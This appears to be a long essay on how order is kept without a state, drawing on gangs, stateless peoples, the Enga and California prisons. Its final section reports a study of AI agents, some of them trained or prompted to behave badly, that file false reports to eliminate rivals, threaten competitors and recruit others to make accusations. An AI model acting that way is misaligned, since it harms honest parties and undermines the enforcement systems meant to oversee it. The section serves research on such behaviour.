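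The distributor passed on much of the cost. Wholesale costs rose by 12% for the shops nearest to where gangs collected the higher payments. Retail prices for medicines rose by 8%, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that patients might have controlled with medicine rose by 9%.

The pact supports Friedman's view that even bitter enemies may find war too expensive and can set up their own way of handling disputes. It also supports Cowen's warning that protectors who make peace with each other may use that peace against their customers. But the pact is not a close test of Cowen's argument about price-fixing, because the distributor had to pay whichever gang controlled the street where it was delivering and could never choose between them. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants likewise must pay whichever lord holds their land.

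Their model assumes that lords take as much from each peasant in war as in peace, but the gangs in El Salvador took less from each delivery while they were at war. Peace between rival protectors can therefore save lives and still make extortion worse. Many Salvadorans might have accepted paying more for food and medicine if it halved the number of murders. But the extra money could also have made the gangs harder to remove.

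## How violent are societies without a state?

Anthropologists have reported rates of violent death among stateless peoples ranging from 6.6 per 100,000 people to several times El Salvador's 2015 murder rate of 103 per 100,000. Any average depends heavily on which peoples it includes and how researchers count the dead.

### What to divide the deaths by

Some researchers report violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, and others report the share of all deaths that were violent. The first figure measures a person's risk of dying violently. The second also depends on how many people die of other causes.

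The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the best-known case for the view that stateless life was extremely violent, relied partly on the share of deaths caused by violence. In his figures, at least 14% of prehistoric hunter-gatherers died violently. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* converts this to at least 420 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, because roughly 3,000 in every 100,000 hunter-gatherers die each year from all causes. In a modern country where only 1,000 in 100,000 die each year, the same 14% would mean 140 violent deaths per 100,000, a third of the hunter-gatherers' risk.

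The problem with rates is that a few killings make them very high in a small group. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013), a compilation its publisher now marks as outdated, lists 29 killings in 35 years among about 150 Goilala people in Papua New Guinea. That is less than one killing a year, but it works out to about 550 per 100,000 people a year, more than five times El Salvador's murder rate in 2015.

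This arithmetic is correct, and the Goilala did run that risk, but a short visit could have produced a very different estimate. If the killings came at random, an anthropologist who stayed for one year had a 44% chance of seeing none and reporting a rate of zero. One who saw a single killing would have reported a rate of 667.

Small groups can also lose a large part of their population in one attack, which no country can. *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017) describes research by Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt on 24 stateless peoples and the countries that fought in the two world wars. The larger the population, the smaller the share that died in conflicts between groups each year. Although this doesn't make life in a small group any safer, it is a good reason not to treat death rates as a measure of how aggressive people are.

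### Foragers, farmers and states

The table gives some of the rates that Our World in Data collected, mostly from the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* (1996).

| People or country | Way of life | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Kato, California, 1840s** | Stateless foragers | 1,450 |
| **Dinka, north-east Africa, 1928** | Stateless herders | 970 |
| **Goilala, Papua New Guinea** | Stateless farmers | 550 |
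| **Mae Enga, Papua New Guinea, 1900–1950** | Stateless farmers | 320 |
| **Tiwi, Australia, 1893–1903** | Stateless foragers | 160 |
| **Andamanese, Indian Ocean** | Stateless foragers | 20 |
| **Central Mexico, 1419–1519** | Early state | 250 |
| **France, 1800–1899** | Modern state | 70 |
| **Germany, 1900–1990** | Modern state | 160 |
| **Japan, 1900–1990** | Modern state | 30 |

Most of the stateless peoples on the full list had higher rates than most of the states, but the ranges overlap. Germany, with two world wars, had the same rate as the Tiwi. The periods are also not comparable. Germany's rate is an average over ninety mostly peaceful years, while the figure for the Kato comes from an article about a single war. "Stateless" is also a loose label, since the Dinka of 1928 were nominally subjects of a British-run government.

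*Violence Before Agriculture*, by Thomson and Halstead, separates nomadic foragers from farmers, which matters because everyone foraged for about 96% of human history. They started from an anthropologist's list of 49 foraging peoples who probably lived most like those before farming, and found usable figures for only eight. The median for these eight was 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, and rates ranged from 6.6 to 330. For small-scale farming peoples, the median was 595, based on data compiled by the primatologist Richard Wrangham and colleagues. Their rough estimate for the whole world in the twentieth century, including wars, genocides and murders, is 75.

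On these figures, stateless farmers faced nearly five times the risk that stateless foragers did. That gap is bigger than the one between the foragers and the twentieth century. Nomads can walk away from a quarrel and have little worth stealing, but farmers who flee lose their houses, fields and stored food.

The forager figures are uncertain. The Murngin of Australia have the highest rate of the eight, about 330, but their ethnographer counted 100 war deaths in twenty years and doubled the number because he was sure he had missed some. Without the doubling, the rate would be about 165. The figure for the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego comes from a period when their population fell from about 3,000 to 400, probably because of contact with outsiders. The figure for the Hadza of Tanzania leaves out any killings by neighbouring peoples.

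### The argument over Pinker's evidence

Pinker also listed 21 prehistoric cases from archaeology in which, on average, 15% of people had died in war. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, kept 14 of them. He dropped three duplicates, a site in Niger with no violent deaths, and three sites with only one each, since one killing is not evidence of a war.

These deletions undermine the average less than they seem to, because three of the four sites with one violent death or none had rates below 3%, and dropping those three raises it. Ferguson's stronger objection is that the remaining cases are exceptionally violent. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, perhaps the earliest known site of a massacre or war, 24 of 59 skeletons were found with pieces of stone that the excavator took for parts of weapons. In a similar cemetery across the Nile, only one of 39 skeletons showed likely signs of violence. The sites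 from the American Midwest and Plains come from the most violent centuries in North American prehistory, and were extreme even for that period.

Archaeologists write more about a mass grave than about a cemetery where everybody died of disease, so a list drawn from famous cases will overstate violence. Thomson and Halstead tried to avoid this by gathering data on 13,732 skeletons from before farming. After adjusting for wounds that leave no mark on bone, which they admit took a lot of guesswork, they estimated a rate of violent death about 1.4 times that of the twentieth century. They concluded that Pinker's figure of 15% is much too high for people before farming, though they agree with him that the world has become less violent since. But only 154 of their skeletons are more than 14,000 years old, so there is very little evidence for most of human history.

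Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, asked what kind of killing foragers did. Wrangham and a co-author had argued that "humans evolved a tendency to kill members of other groups", and the economist Samuel Bowles had estimated that conflict between groups caused 14% of deaths in a sample of foraging peoples. Fry and Söderberg read the earliest good descriptions of 21 nomadic foraging societies from a standard anthropological sample and found 148 lethal incidents. In 55% of the incidents with clear information, one person killed one other. Men fought over a particular woman, avenged a relative, or quarrelled over an insult or stolen honey. Ten of the 21 societies had no incident with more than one killer.

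The Tiwi accounted for 69 of the incidents, and for 38 of the 50 that arose from disputes between groups. In the other twenty societies, only about 15% of incidents arose from such disputes. Nomadic foragers therefore seem to have killed mostly for personal reasons, but this does not show that they killed rarely. Fry and Söderberg counted incidents without adjusting for population or the number of years covered, and they counted an attack that killed ten people the same as one that killed a single person.

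Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that they had answered a different question from his, which was whether fighting between groups killed enough people to affect human evolution. Such fighting could have done so even if most killings were personal. He also counts any killing in which members of one group cooperate against a member of another, whatever their motive, so his total includes killings in revenge raids that Fry and Söderberg would call feuds.

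Bowles also objects that the sample leaves out foragers who settled beside good fishing grounds, some of whom fought a great deal. All 21 societies also lived under at least the formal authority of a state when anthropologists described them, and states try to suppress private fighting. Between 1872 and 1902, one Andamanese tribe killed four members of other tribes in raids that Fry and Söderberg's data omit.

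Contact with states can also push the figures up. Thomson and Halstead point out that most war deaths in two of the societies Bowles uses, the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, came from conflicts with outsiders who were moving onto their land. Bowles answers that dropping the two disputed estimates lowers war's average share of deaths among living peoples only from 14% to 11%. That is a fair defence of his evolutionary argument, which requires only a substantial number of war deaths, but a weaker one of using eight societies to represent all foragers.

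### When the state does the killing

In *From Warre to Tyranny*, the sociologist Mark Cooney (1997) reviewed evidence on war, rebellion, homicide and execution, and found a U-shaped pattern. Lethal conflict tends to be high where there is no state, lowest where state power is intermediate, and high again where the state is extremely strong or centralised. Hobbes, by contrast, expected violence to fall once a common power ruled everybody.

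Murder statistics usually leave out people governments kill, so including executions and rebellions makes a large difference. *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) estimated that governments and other armed groups killed nearly 170 million people in genocides, massacres and similar killings between 1900 and 1987. A regime's degree of totalitarianism explained this killing better than ethnic diversity or poverty did.

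Rummel's total comes to 64 deaths per 100,000 a year when spread over 88 years and an average world population of about 3 billion. Our World in Data, using a different historian's count, gives only 60 for the century's wars and genocides together. The modern death rate is therefore uncertain too, and if Rummel is right, the gap between nomadic foragers and the twentieth century is smaller than Thomson and Halstead's figures suggest.

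We cannot predict from Cooney's pattern what would happen if a particular country lost its government. People living under a peaceful state would have more to lose than people living under a very violent one.

### Somalia before and after 1991

Somalia is the most-studied recent case. The dictator Mohamed Siad Barre fell in January 1991, and the country then had no effective central government for many years, although clans continued to settle disputes under xeer. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), Leeson, the economist who studied pirates, compared 18 welfare indicators from the last years of Barre's rule with their values for 2000 to 2005 and found that 14 had improved. The table shows some that improved and some that did not.

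| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| **Life expectancy, in years** | 46 | 48.5 |
| **Infant deaths per 1,000 births** | 152 | 115 |
| **Maternal deaths per 100,000 births** | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| **People in extreme poverty** | 60% | 43% |
| **Adult literacy** | 24% | 19% |
| **School enrolment** | 13% | 7.5% |

Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh compared Somalia with other sub-Saharan countries in *Somalia After State Collapse* (2008). They concluded that Somalia was still very poor but had improved relative to them.

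None of Leeson's 18 indicators measures killing, so the comparison is about general welfare. The data are also poor. For example, the share of babies with a low birth weight supposedly fell from 16% to 0.3%, far below the figure in any rich country. The two periods also leave out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which probably killed more than 200,000 people.

Foreign aid might explain some of the gains, since international agencies paid for many of the vaccinations, but it cannot easily explain all of them, because Barre's government had also been one of Africa's largest recipients of aid per person. Money from Somalis abroad, many of whom had left because of the war, also helped.

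Barre's last years are also an unusually low standard of comparison. In 1988 his forces bombed the northern city of Hargeisa and killed tens of thousands of civilians. Leeson accepts this and builds his argument on it, claiming only that having no state can be better than having a very predatory one. "Stateless" Somalia also included Somaliland, which declared independence in 1991 and built a fairly effective government of its own, so some of the improvement may have come from places that had a state.

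A larger problem is that health was improving in much of Africa anyway. Comparing Somalia with its neighbours corrects for this only if they faced the same shocks. Life expectancy fell in Kenya during the 1990s largely because of HIV, which spread much less in Somalia. Somalia could therefore have gained on Kenya for reasons unrelated to government.

Later figures are less favourable. In United Nations estimates published in 2014, 180 of every 1,000 Somali children born in 1990 died before the age of five, almost exactly the average for sub-Saharan Africa. By 2013 the Somali figure had fallen to 146, but the regional average had fallen further, to 92. These estimates rest on few surveys, and foreign intervention and war disrupted the anarchy of the later years. Ethiopia invaded in 2006, and foreign-backed governments then fought al-Shabaab. A famine during that war killed about 258,000 people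 between 2010 and 2012.

Somalia's record reasonably supports the claim that some aspects of life improved after its murderous government fell, but it offers little evidence that statelessness caused the improvement.

### Producers and predators in the laboratory

An experiment can hold other conditions constant, which historical studies cannot do. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten American students play thirty rounds of a game in which each chose to be a producer or a predator. The instructions used neutral labels for both roles. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators took a share of whatever the producers made. The producers' average defence effort determined how much everyone earned.

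If everyone had produced and spent no time on defence, each player would have earned $6 a round. But predators were so effective that robbing paid better than producing unless producers spent more than about 77% of their time on defence. The theory predicted that self-interested players would split into seven predators, earning 60 cents each, and three producers, spending 70% of their time on defence and earning 41 cents each.

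Three other groups had an eleventh player, the "agent", who set the level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. The agent earned the same as a producer. His best choice was 80%, the lowest level on offer that made robbery unprofitable. Everyone should then produce and earn $1.20.

Without an agent, an average of slightly more than seven of the ten players chose to rob in the last ten rounds. Producers spent an average of only 56% of their time on defence, and only 29% in one session. In two rounds of that session, all ten players chose to rob, so nobody produced anything to steal. With an agent, fewer than one player in ten chose to rob in the last ten rounds. Agents sometimes cut defence to 70%, hoping everyone would keep producing, but between four and eight players immediately turned to robbery.

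Players with an agent earned $34.95 on average, compared with $28.60 for those without. The gap was much smaller than the theory predicted, partly because agents took about ten rounds to find the right level, and partly because producers without an agent spent more of their time making goods than expected.

The experiment shows that a coordinating agent can prevent a great deal of waste, but its design removed the main danger of having one, because the agent could not take anything from the producers. The lord in Konrad and Skaperdas's model takes all he can. The players without an agent also lacked most of what keeps order in real stateless societies, since they could not talk, identify a robber, refuse to deal with him or take revenge. Duffy and Kim therefore compared an honest government with a group of strangers who had no self-enforcing arrangement.

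### Which comparisons can be trusted?

The most informative evidence on killing would follow the same people before and after a state took control. Our World in Data has one such comparison, for the !Kung of the Kalahari. Their rate of killing was 42 per 100,000 people a year before firm state authority and 29 afterwards. An early ethnographer cited by Thomson and Halstead reported that murders in the Andaman Islands stopped after the British hanged a man for murder. Both examples support Hobbes, but they come from small populations that were changing in many other ways.

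Even a reliably measured fall in deaths may not mean that people attack each other less. Thomson and Halstead cite a study estimating that American murder rates would be three to five times higher if the treatment of injuries had not improved since 1960. Stateless peoples had no surgeons, so more of their fights ended in death.

The difference in violence between nomadic foragers and small-scale farmers is more reliable than any single average for "stateless societies", because it is large and several separate studies have found that farmers fought more wars. Neither group had a state, so the absence of one cannot explain the difference. It is also fairly safe to say that stateless farming peoples had higher rates of violent death than most modern countries, since their median was about eight times the twentieth-century estimate. The median for nomadic foragers was less than twice that estimate,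 and errors in the data could easily explain a gap that small.

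## What makes such orders break down, and can they be rebuilt?

Stateless farmers have killed one another much more often than stateless foragers have, so something besides the lack of a ruler must affect how well people keep the peace. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) argues that a lot depends on how much a group can gain by fighting harder.

### When fighting pays too well

In Hirshleifer's model, rival groups divide their effort between living off the resources they hold and fighting to defend or seize resources. The division of territory can last without anyone enforcing it if fighting a little harder would lose a group more production than it would gain from the extra territory.

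Whether it lasts depends on decisiveness, which Hirshleifer measures with a number *m*. If two sides put efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first side's share of the resources is

*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ).

The table shows what happens if one side starts with an effort of 60 and the other with 40, and each then fights in proportion to what it holds.

| *m* | Stronger side's share | One round later | Two rounds later |
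|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| **1** | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **3** | 77% | 97% | Almost 100% |

When *m* is below 1, extra effort brings strongly diminishing returns and the weaker side recovers. When it is 3, the winner of the first round has more to fight with in the second and soon owns nearly everything. Anarchy in this model is therefore stable only if *m* is below 1.

The groups must also have enough left after fighting to live on. With two equal sides, each does best in the long run by putting *m*/(2 − *m*) of its resources into fighting, which is a third when *m* is 0.5 and two-thirds when *m* is 0.8. People who need half their resources to feed themselves would starve at 0.8, even though neither side could conquer the other. Fighting also increases with the number of rivals. With *m* at 0.5, ten equal groups would each put 47% of their resources into it.

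When anarchy fails, it may give way to a hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy. In amorphy, nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find as they move about, like fish in the open sea.

People in real groups would rather let somebody else do the fighting. When Hausken (2006) added this problem to the model in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, he got the opposite result, with groups able to go on producing and fighting even when decisiveness is above 1 and their members need a high income. A fighter bears the whole risk of a raid but has to share the captured land, so he holds back. Free riding weakened the defence of Konrad and Skaperdas's villagers, but here it limits attacks on neighbouring groups.

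As fighting becomes more decisive, the balance between Hausken's groups still becomes gradually easier to upset, and fewer groups can survive side by side. His result suggests that anything that overcomes people's reluctance to fight, such as money to hire outsiders, could make anarchy less stable.

### How a few aggressors can teach everyone to fight

People under anarchy also differ in what they want. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, follows Hobbes in assuming that moderates like mutual peace best, while dominators would rather exploit peaceful people. Nobody knows how the others will behave, so people learn from how others have treated them. Moderates begin to attack first once they expect too many attacks.

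An invented example shows how this can spread. In a group of a hundred people, five are dominators, who always attack. The rest are moderates, who attack out of fear once enough of the people around them are attacking. Five moderates attack when that share reaches 5%, ten more at 10%, twenty more at 20% and the other sixty at 40%. The five dominators frighten the first five moderates into attacking, those ten attackers frighten the next ten, and so on until all hundred are at war. But if the moderates who attack at 10% held out until 15%, the same five dominators would start a fight that stopped at ten people.

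Vanderschraaf likewise finds that his model can end in peace or war depending on how it starts. But a small percentage of dominators is liable to lead everyone to war, and he concludes that Hobbes's war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances. That seems too strong, given how long some stateless peoples have kept their quarrels within limits. The moderates in the example cannot tell a dominator from anybody else, whereas merchants who knew which agent had cheated could avoid him and go on trusting the rest.

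### War and exchange among the Enga

The best-documented case of an order that broke down and then partly recovered comes from the Enga, about 500,000 people who grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Before Australian officials took control after the Second World War, they lived in clans of a few hundred to a thousand people and had no ruler. Their leaders, called big men, won followers by mediating disputes, speaking well and organising exchanges of pigs. They had influence but no power over others, according to *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu, 2024).

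Clans often fought their neighbours over an insult, an injury or a theft. Wiessner (2006) argues in *From Spears to M-16s* that the clans also needed one another for marriage and trade. She objects that some anthropologists overlook how much this mattered when they claim that such groups attack whenever they are strong enough to win. A clan wanted to show that it could defend itself, but it had little to gain from ruining the families its wives came from.

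Around 1850, clans also began to compensate their enemies, mostly with pigs. Peace had become more valuable because a cycle of ceremonial exchange called the Tee was growing. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tee linked about 40,000 people in 355 clans.

The average Enga war before colonial rule killed 3.7 people, according to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012). Keeley's figures for 1900 to 1950 give the Mae Enga, one branch of the Enga, a violent death rate of 320 per 100,000 a year, or 1.6 deaths a year in a clan of 500. If each war killed 3.7 people across two clans, a clan would have to fight nearly every year to lose that many. Either wars were small but very frequent, or the rate is too high. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who has worked with the Enga since 1985, suspects that some scholars overstate death rates from before colonial times.

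The Australians suppressed most of the fighting for a few decades, but it resumed in the 1970s, around the time of Papua New Guinea's independence. The Enga still fought with bows and arrows then, and Wiessner used to take her lunch up a hill to watch.

### Young men with rifles

The Enga had rejected guns in warfare to avoid carnage. In 1990 some young men broke this norm, to the dismay of most people. This started an arms race, because a clan whose neighbours had rifles could hardly keep to bows. The guns came from businessmen, politicians, the police and the army.

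*Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu 2012) uses records of 501 wars and 129 court sessions to study what followed. Young men aged about 17 to 28 took charge of the fighting. They replaced pitched battles with ambushes and raids, and clans hired gunmen known as Rambos, after the films. When one elder tried to settle a conflict as he had in the past, young men with rifles told him, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone."

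The wars killed 4,816 people between 1991 and 2010. Fighters burned schools and missions, and thousands of people became refugees. The University of Utah reports how the average number of deaths per war changed.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| **Before colonial rule** | 3.7 |
| **1991–1995** | 19 |
| **1996–2000** | 17 |
| **2001–2005** | 10 |
| **2006–2010** | 5 |

Spread over twenty years and 400,000 to 500,000 people, the total comes to between 48 and 60 deaths per 100,000 a year. Keeley's figure for the Mae Enga in the early twentieth century, when they had no guns, is far higher. The comparison is loose because the modern figure counts only war deaths and averages in districts that were at peace. Still, the period before guns was not peaceful. Guns made each war several times deadlier and took decisions about war away from people who knew how to stop one.

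### How the courts regained some control

Around 2005 the Enga began to turn against the wars. Wiessner attributes this to exhaustion, the churches and the village courts, which she considers the most suitable institution for ending the fighting. The fighters had depended on other people's money and approval. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* quotes her as saying that once the public turned against the fighting, "there wasn't much the youth could do."

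The courts meet in the open air, with local leaders as magistrates and a crowd that joins in. A branch called Operation Mekim Save deals with conflicts between clans. Its magistrates hear both sides, often over several sessions, and try to get them to agree on compensation. They send about a quarter of the parties home to drink Coca-Cola together and look for a solution themselves.

The clan has to help pay for what its gunmen do, much as a Nuer killer's family did. According to Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars*, clans had celebrated these fighters, known as Rambos, for protecting them. But if a man repeatedly cost them money, they came to call him a "rubbish man" and shun him.

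*The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner 2020) reports a gentler version of this in lesser disputes, based on 333 village court cases about marriage, land, property and assault. People who were not involved in a wrong rarely punished the offender. They often helped him pay compensation instead, but gave repeat offenders less and less help. In these cases, third parties enforced norms mainly by withdrawing support.

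A 1974 law provided for these courts, and the government pays the magistrates a small salary and limits the cases they can hear. Operation Mekim Save officially has no jurisdiction over murder, but it hears murder cases when people refuse to go to the formal courts and might otherwise fight. State recognition gave the magistrates a public standing that a Nuer leopard-skin chief lacked, but they had no force strong enough to make an armed clan obey. Wiessner, quoted in Pacific Standard, observed that people turned to these courts "knowing that no outside force would intervene."

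The state's district courts did worse. Only a tenth of their cases led to a fine or jail, because witnesses stayed away or the parties took the dispute to the customary courts. In those courts, 98% of cases ended with a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate. An agreement to negotiate is only a start, so the courts settled fewer than 98% of the disputes.

The timing supports Wiessner and Pupu's account only in part. Deaths per war had already fallen by almost half before the last five-year period, which suggests that exhaustion was reducing deaths before the courts recovered. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so at first the magistrates seem to have stopped wars early rather than prevented them. The share of wars that ended with five deaths or fewer rose from 23% in 1991 to 1995 to 74% in 2006 to 2010. Pacific Standard also reports that wars fell from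 a peak of 149 to 28 by 2010 and 2011. The drop may be less steep than it looks, because 501 wars in twenty years is only about 25 a year, so the peak figure probably covers several years.

### The fighting returns

Wiessner and Pupu thought the peace was insecure. They warned that discontented young men and disputes over natural resources could bring another round of war, and that people in growing clans might refuse to pay for kinsmen they barely knew.

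The worst single event since then grew out of a killing over land in November 2021. According to UCDP, a Swedish database of armed conflicts, the dead man's tribe and its allies killed five people in return, more tribes joined in after an ambush at a funeral, and a ceasefire in September 2023 broke down within months. In February 2024 the Ambulin tribe heard that its enemies might be about to attack and ambushed them first, which is what Hobbes meant by anticipation. UCDP estimates that 60 to 70 people died. RNZ's *Leaders of PNG province plagued by violence* (2026) puts the toll at 49 or more, and even that is about as many as died in ten average wars from 2006 to 2010.

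The two sides made a new ceasefire in March 2024 and signed a peace accord that July. In October police accused the Ambulin of breaching the accord with a killing, according to NBC PNG's *Wapenamanda tribal peace accord broken* (2024). Fighting broke out in the same district again in August 2025. A war between two other tribes, the Yakuman and the Yangukim, began that month and had killed 31 people by November, according to UCDP's *Yakuman* entry. In June 2026 even a compensation ceremony led to killings. *Enga PPC Says the Law Will Take Its Course* (Jimal 2026) reports that police allege drunk people interfered with the exchange and started a dispute.

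The earlier remedy works less well now partly because money comes from outside the clans. Sinclair Dinnen and Miranda Forsyth, in the Lowy Institute's *Hiremen* (2026), describe politicians and businessmen, many in distant cities, who pay for guns, ammunition and hired fighters, especially around elections. "The fight has a father," people say of these backers. Villagers tired of war can stop contributing, but they cannot make a politician in the capital stop. A hired gunman may have no relatives in the clan he fights for, and he will not be there when compensation is due.

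Massacres also make compensation harder to pay. Suppose a clan of 100 households owes 40 pigs for each person it kills. After one death, each household owes less than half a pig, but after an ambush that kills 50 people, each owes 20 pigs, which few could pay. Custom also required the two sides' losses to be roughly equal before they could make peace. After a massacre, the side that suffered it could even the losses only by killing many more people.

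The government announced a gun buyback scheme in March 2026 and has since declared a national amnesty. *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province* (Dumavi 2026) reports that Enga's governor supported the amnesty in August but complained that nobody had formally briefed the provinces. In September, people in the neighbouring Southern Highlands handed in 19 firearms (Jimal 2026, *Locals in Southern Highlands Surrender Firearms*). RNZ reports an estimate that the Highlands may hold as many as 100,000 illegal guns, and police and soldiers sold many of them.

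This evidence weakens the conclusion that customary institutions can control modern weapons, although the fall in deaths that Wiessner and Pupu measured still stands. The courts helped people end wars they were tired of and had been paying for, but did not give elders lasting control over armed men. Without a count of later wars to compare with the 501, it is hard to say how far the Enga have relapsed. For 2023, Devpolicy Blog's *Enga tribal violence* (2024) gives 60 deaths, while UCDP reports that fighting had killed hundreds in the region by August.

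### From a convict code to prison gangs

Population growth, one of the dangers Wiessner and Pupu saw ahead for the Enga, had already undermined an informal order in California's prisons. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek describes how prisoners managed without gangs for about a century. They followed a convict code that required them to pay their debts, leave other prisoners' property alone and never inform. Prisoners shunned or beat anyone who broke it. Skarbek argues that this worked because the prisons were small enough for prisoners to know one another's reputations.

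The formula for imperfect detection shows why size matters. A prisoner who gives the next round a weight of 0.8 will deal honestly if the chance of being found out is at least one in four. If 200 men know his reputation, the chance that the next man he deals with has heard he is a cheat is 40% in a prison of 500, but only 5% in a prison of 4,000, where he gains more by cheating.

California's prison population grew after the Second World War, and the newcomers were younger and more ethnically mixed. Prisoners formed the Mexican Mafia in 1957, and other gangs followed in the 1960s. In the system that developed, a new arrival has to join a group, usually of his own race, and show papers proving he is not an informer or a sex offender. If he fails to pay a debt to someone in another group, his own group may pay it, make him work it off or beat him. Skarbek calls this a community responsibility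 system, a term he takes from Greif's work on medieval trade. Since a man who sells drugs on credit cannot know the reputations of 4,000 prisoners, he can rely on the reputations of a few groups instead.

This is close to the in-group policing that Fearon and Laitin described, and it allows strangers to trade. It also forces prisoners into racially separate groups, and a fight between two men can become a fight between hundreds. The gangs keep order but also extort money, and prisoners they reject have to ask the guards for protection.

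The timing only partly fits Skarbek's theory. The number of prisoners rose from about 25,000 in 1980 to more than 170,000 in 2006, so most of the growth came after the main gangs had formed. Growth explains the gangs' spread better than their beginnings, which may have resulted as much from racial conflict and the arrival of men from street gangs. Comparisons in his later book, *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), support the theory better. California's women's prisons, which hold far fewer people, did not develop comparable gangs. Neither did a small unit for gay men and transgender women in Los Angeles's jail, although gangs were powerful elsewhere in the jail.

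### Which breakdowns can people repair?

The table compares six ways a self-enforcing arrangement can fail. The last column is a judgement about the cases rather than a finding from any one study.

| What changes | Why the rules stop working | Example | Prospects for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons become more decisive** | A successful attack wins so much that retaliation no longer deters it | Enga after 1990 | Fair while the public pays for the fighting, poor once others do |
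| **Power becomes concentrated** | Nobody dares to punish the strongest party | Iceland, where a few families acquired the chieftaincies | Poor, because those who want competition back lack the strength to restore it |
| **Horizons shorten** | Offenders will not need the victim's goodwill later | Whalers leaving the industry, hired gunmen | Fair if someone who is staying can answer for them |
| **Information is lost** | People cannot tell who has cheated before | California's prisons | Good, if groups vouch for their members |
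| **Numbers grow** | People deal with more strangers and feel less bound to pay for one another | California's prisons, and a risk for Enga clans | Fair, but smaller groups may become hostile to one another |
| **An outsider conquers or suppresses the group** | The outsider's force outweighs any punishment the members can impose | Atlantic pirates, whom governments hunted down and cut off from markets | Poor unless the outsider leaves or permits the old rules |

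Weapons can become deadlier without becoming more decisive. If both sides buy rifles, more people die, but neither side necessarily gains land, so death tolls alone are not enough to show that the Enga crossed Hirshleifer's threshold. Stronger evidence is that fighters emptied whole valleys in the 1990s and that tribes now fight to take over their enemies' land, according to ACLED's *The worsening trend of violence in Papua New Guinea* (2024). A clan that drives its rival away for good does not have to live beside it, so repeated dealing no longer restrains it. However, nobody has measured *m* for the Enga. Defeated tribes also often find new allies and return, which suggests that victory is less decisive than the winners hope.

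The Enga case also fits Hausken's account of free riding. A clan whose own sons must fight has a reason to hesitate, but a rich backer with hired gunmen can start a war without persuading anyone to risk his life for the clan. The gunmen tend to die young, so the threat of losing future dealings means little to them.

These changes also reinforce one another. The growth of California's prisons mattered largely because it destroyed information about reputations. *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?* (O'Regan, 2026) finds that violence in Enga clusters near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long disputed land and royalties. A rich prize makes fighting more attractive even if weapons stay the same, and it gives outsiders a reason to pay for it.

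Enga clans and Californian prisoners both restored some order by making a group answer for its members. This works if the group can control the offender and has something to lose. *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace* (Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen, Devpolicy Blog, 2025) proposes extending the principle to the Enga's wealthy backers. Leaders would promise in court not to support violence and put up money that they would forfeit if they broke the promise. The post also proposes that the government fund local people to monitor each peace agreement and respond to small breaches before they grow.

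A court would still have to find out who paid the gunmen and dare to take the money from some of the most powerful people in the country. Earlier gun buy-backs in Enga failed, and Kipongi and colleagues think a new one could succeed only if people felt safe enough to give up their weapons. The general election due in 2027 will show whether candidates are willing to stop paying gunmen.

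## Do today's AI agents keep order among themselves?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can keep order among themselves, as Enga clans and Californian prisoners have had to. An agent in these experiments is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose its next action from a description of its situation. Several agents usually share a simulated world where they can trade, vote, and report or rob one another, and the researchers decide what each action does.

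### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulations and let the agents report one another for breaking the rules. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users, under rules against deceptive and discriminatory posts. In the second, 16 to 64 agents ran rival chatbot services, and simulated users compared their answers in pairs. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished a lake that they could ruin by overfishing. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing in the remaining rounds.

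Half the agents were good and half were bad, and all ran on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training the model further on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The matching good agents had extra training on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents had only prompts, which ranged from telling them to win at all costs to explicitly instructing them to use reports as a weapon.

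Under the simplest rule, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in advertising and chatbots a much larger share of their reports was false. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, though nobody had trained them to do this. In these two settings, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

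In the fishery, the badly trained agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An honest advertiser takes votes from its rivals just as a dishonest one does, so its rivals gain by getting rid of either. An agent that overfishes, however, leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. Pirates had a similar reason to punish theft from the common stock. But agents prompted to win at all costs accused others so freely that most of the agents in the fishery were gone within three rounds.

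More training on bad examples led to more false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference. Agents built on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, and trained on bad examples also filed mostly false reports in advertising and chatbots. In rare cases, bad agents threatened their competitors or tried to recruit others to make accusations.

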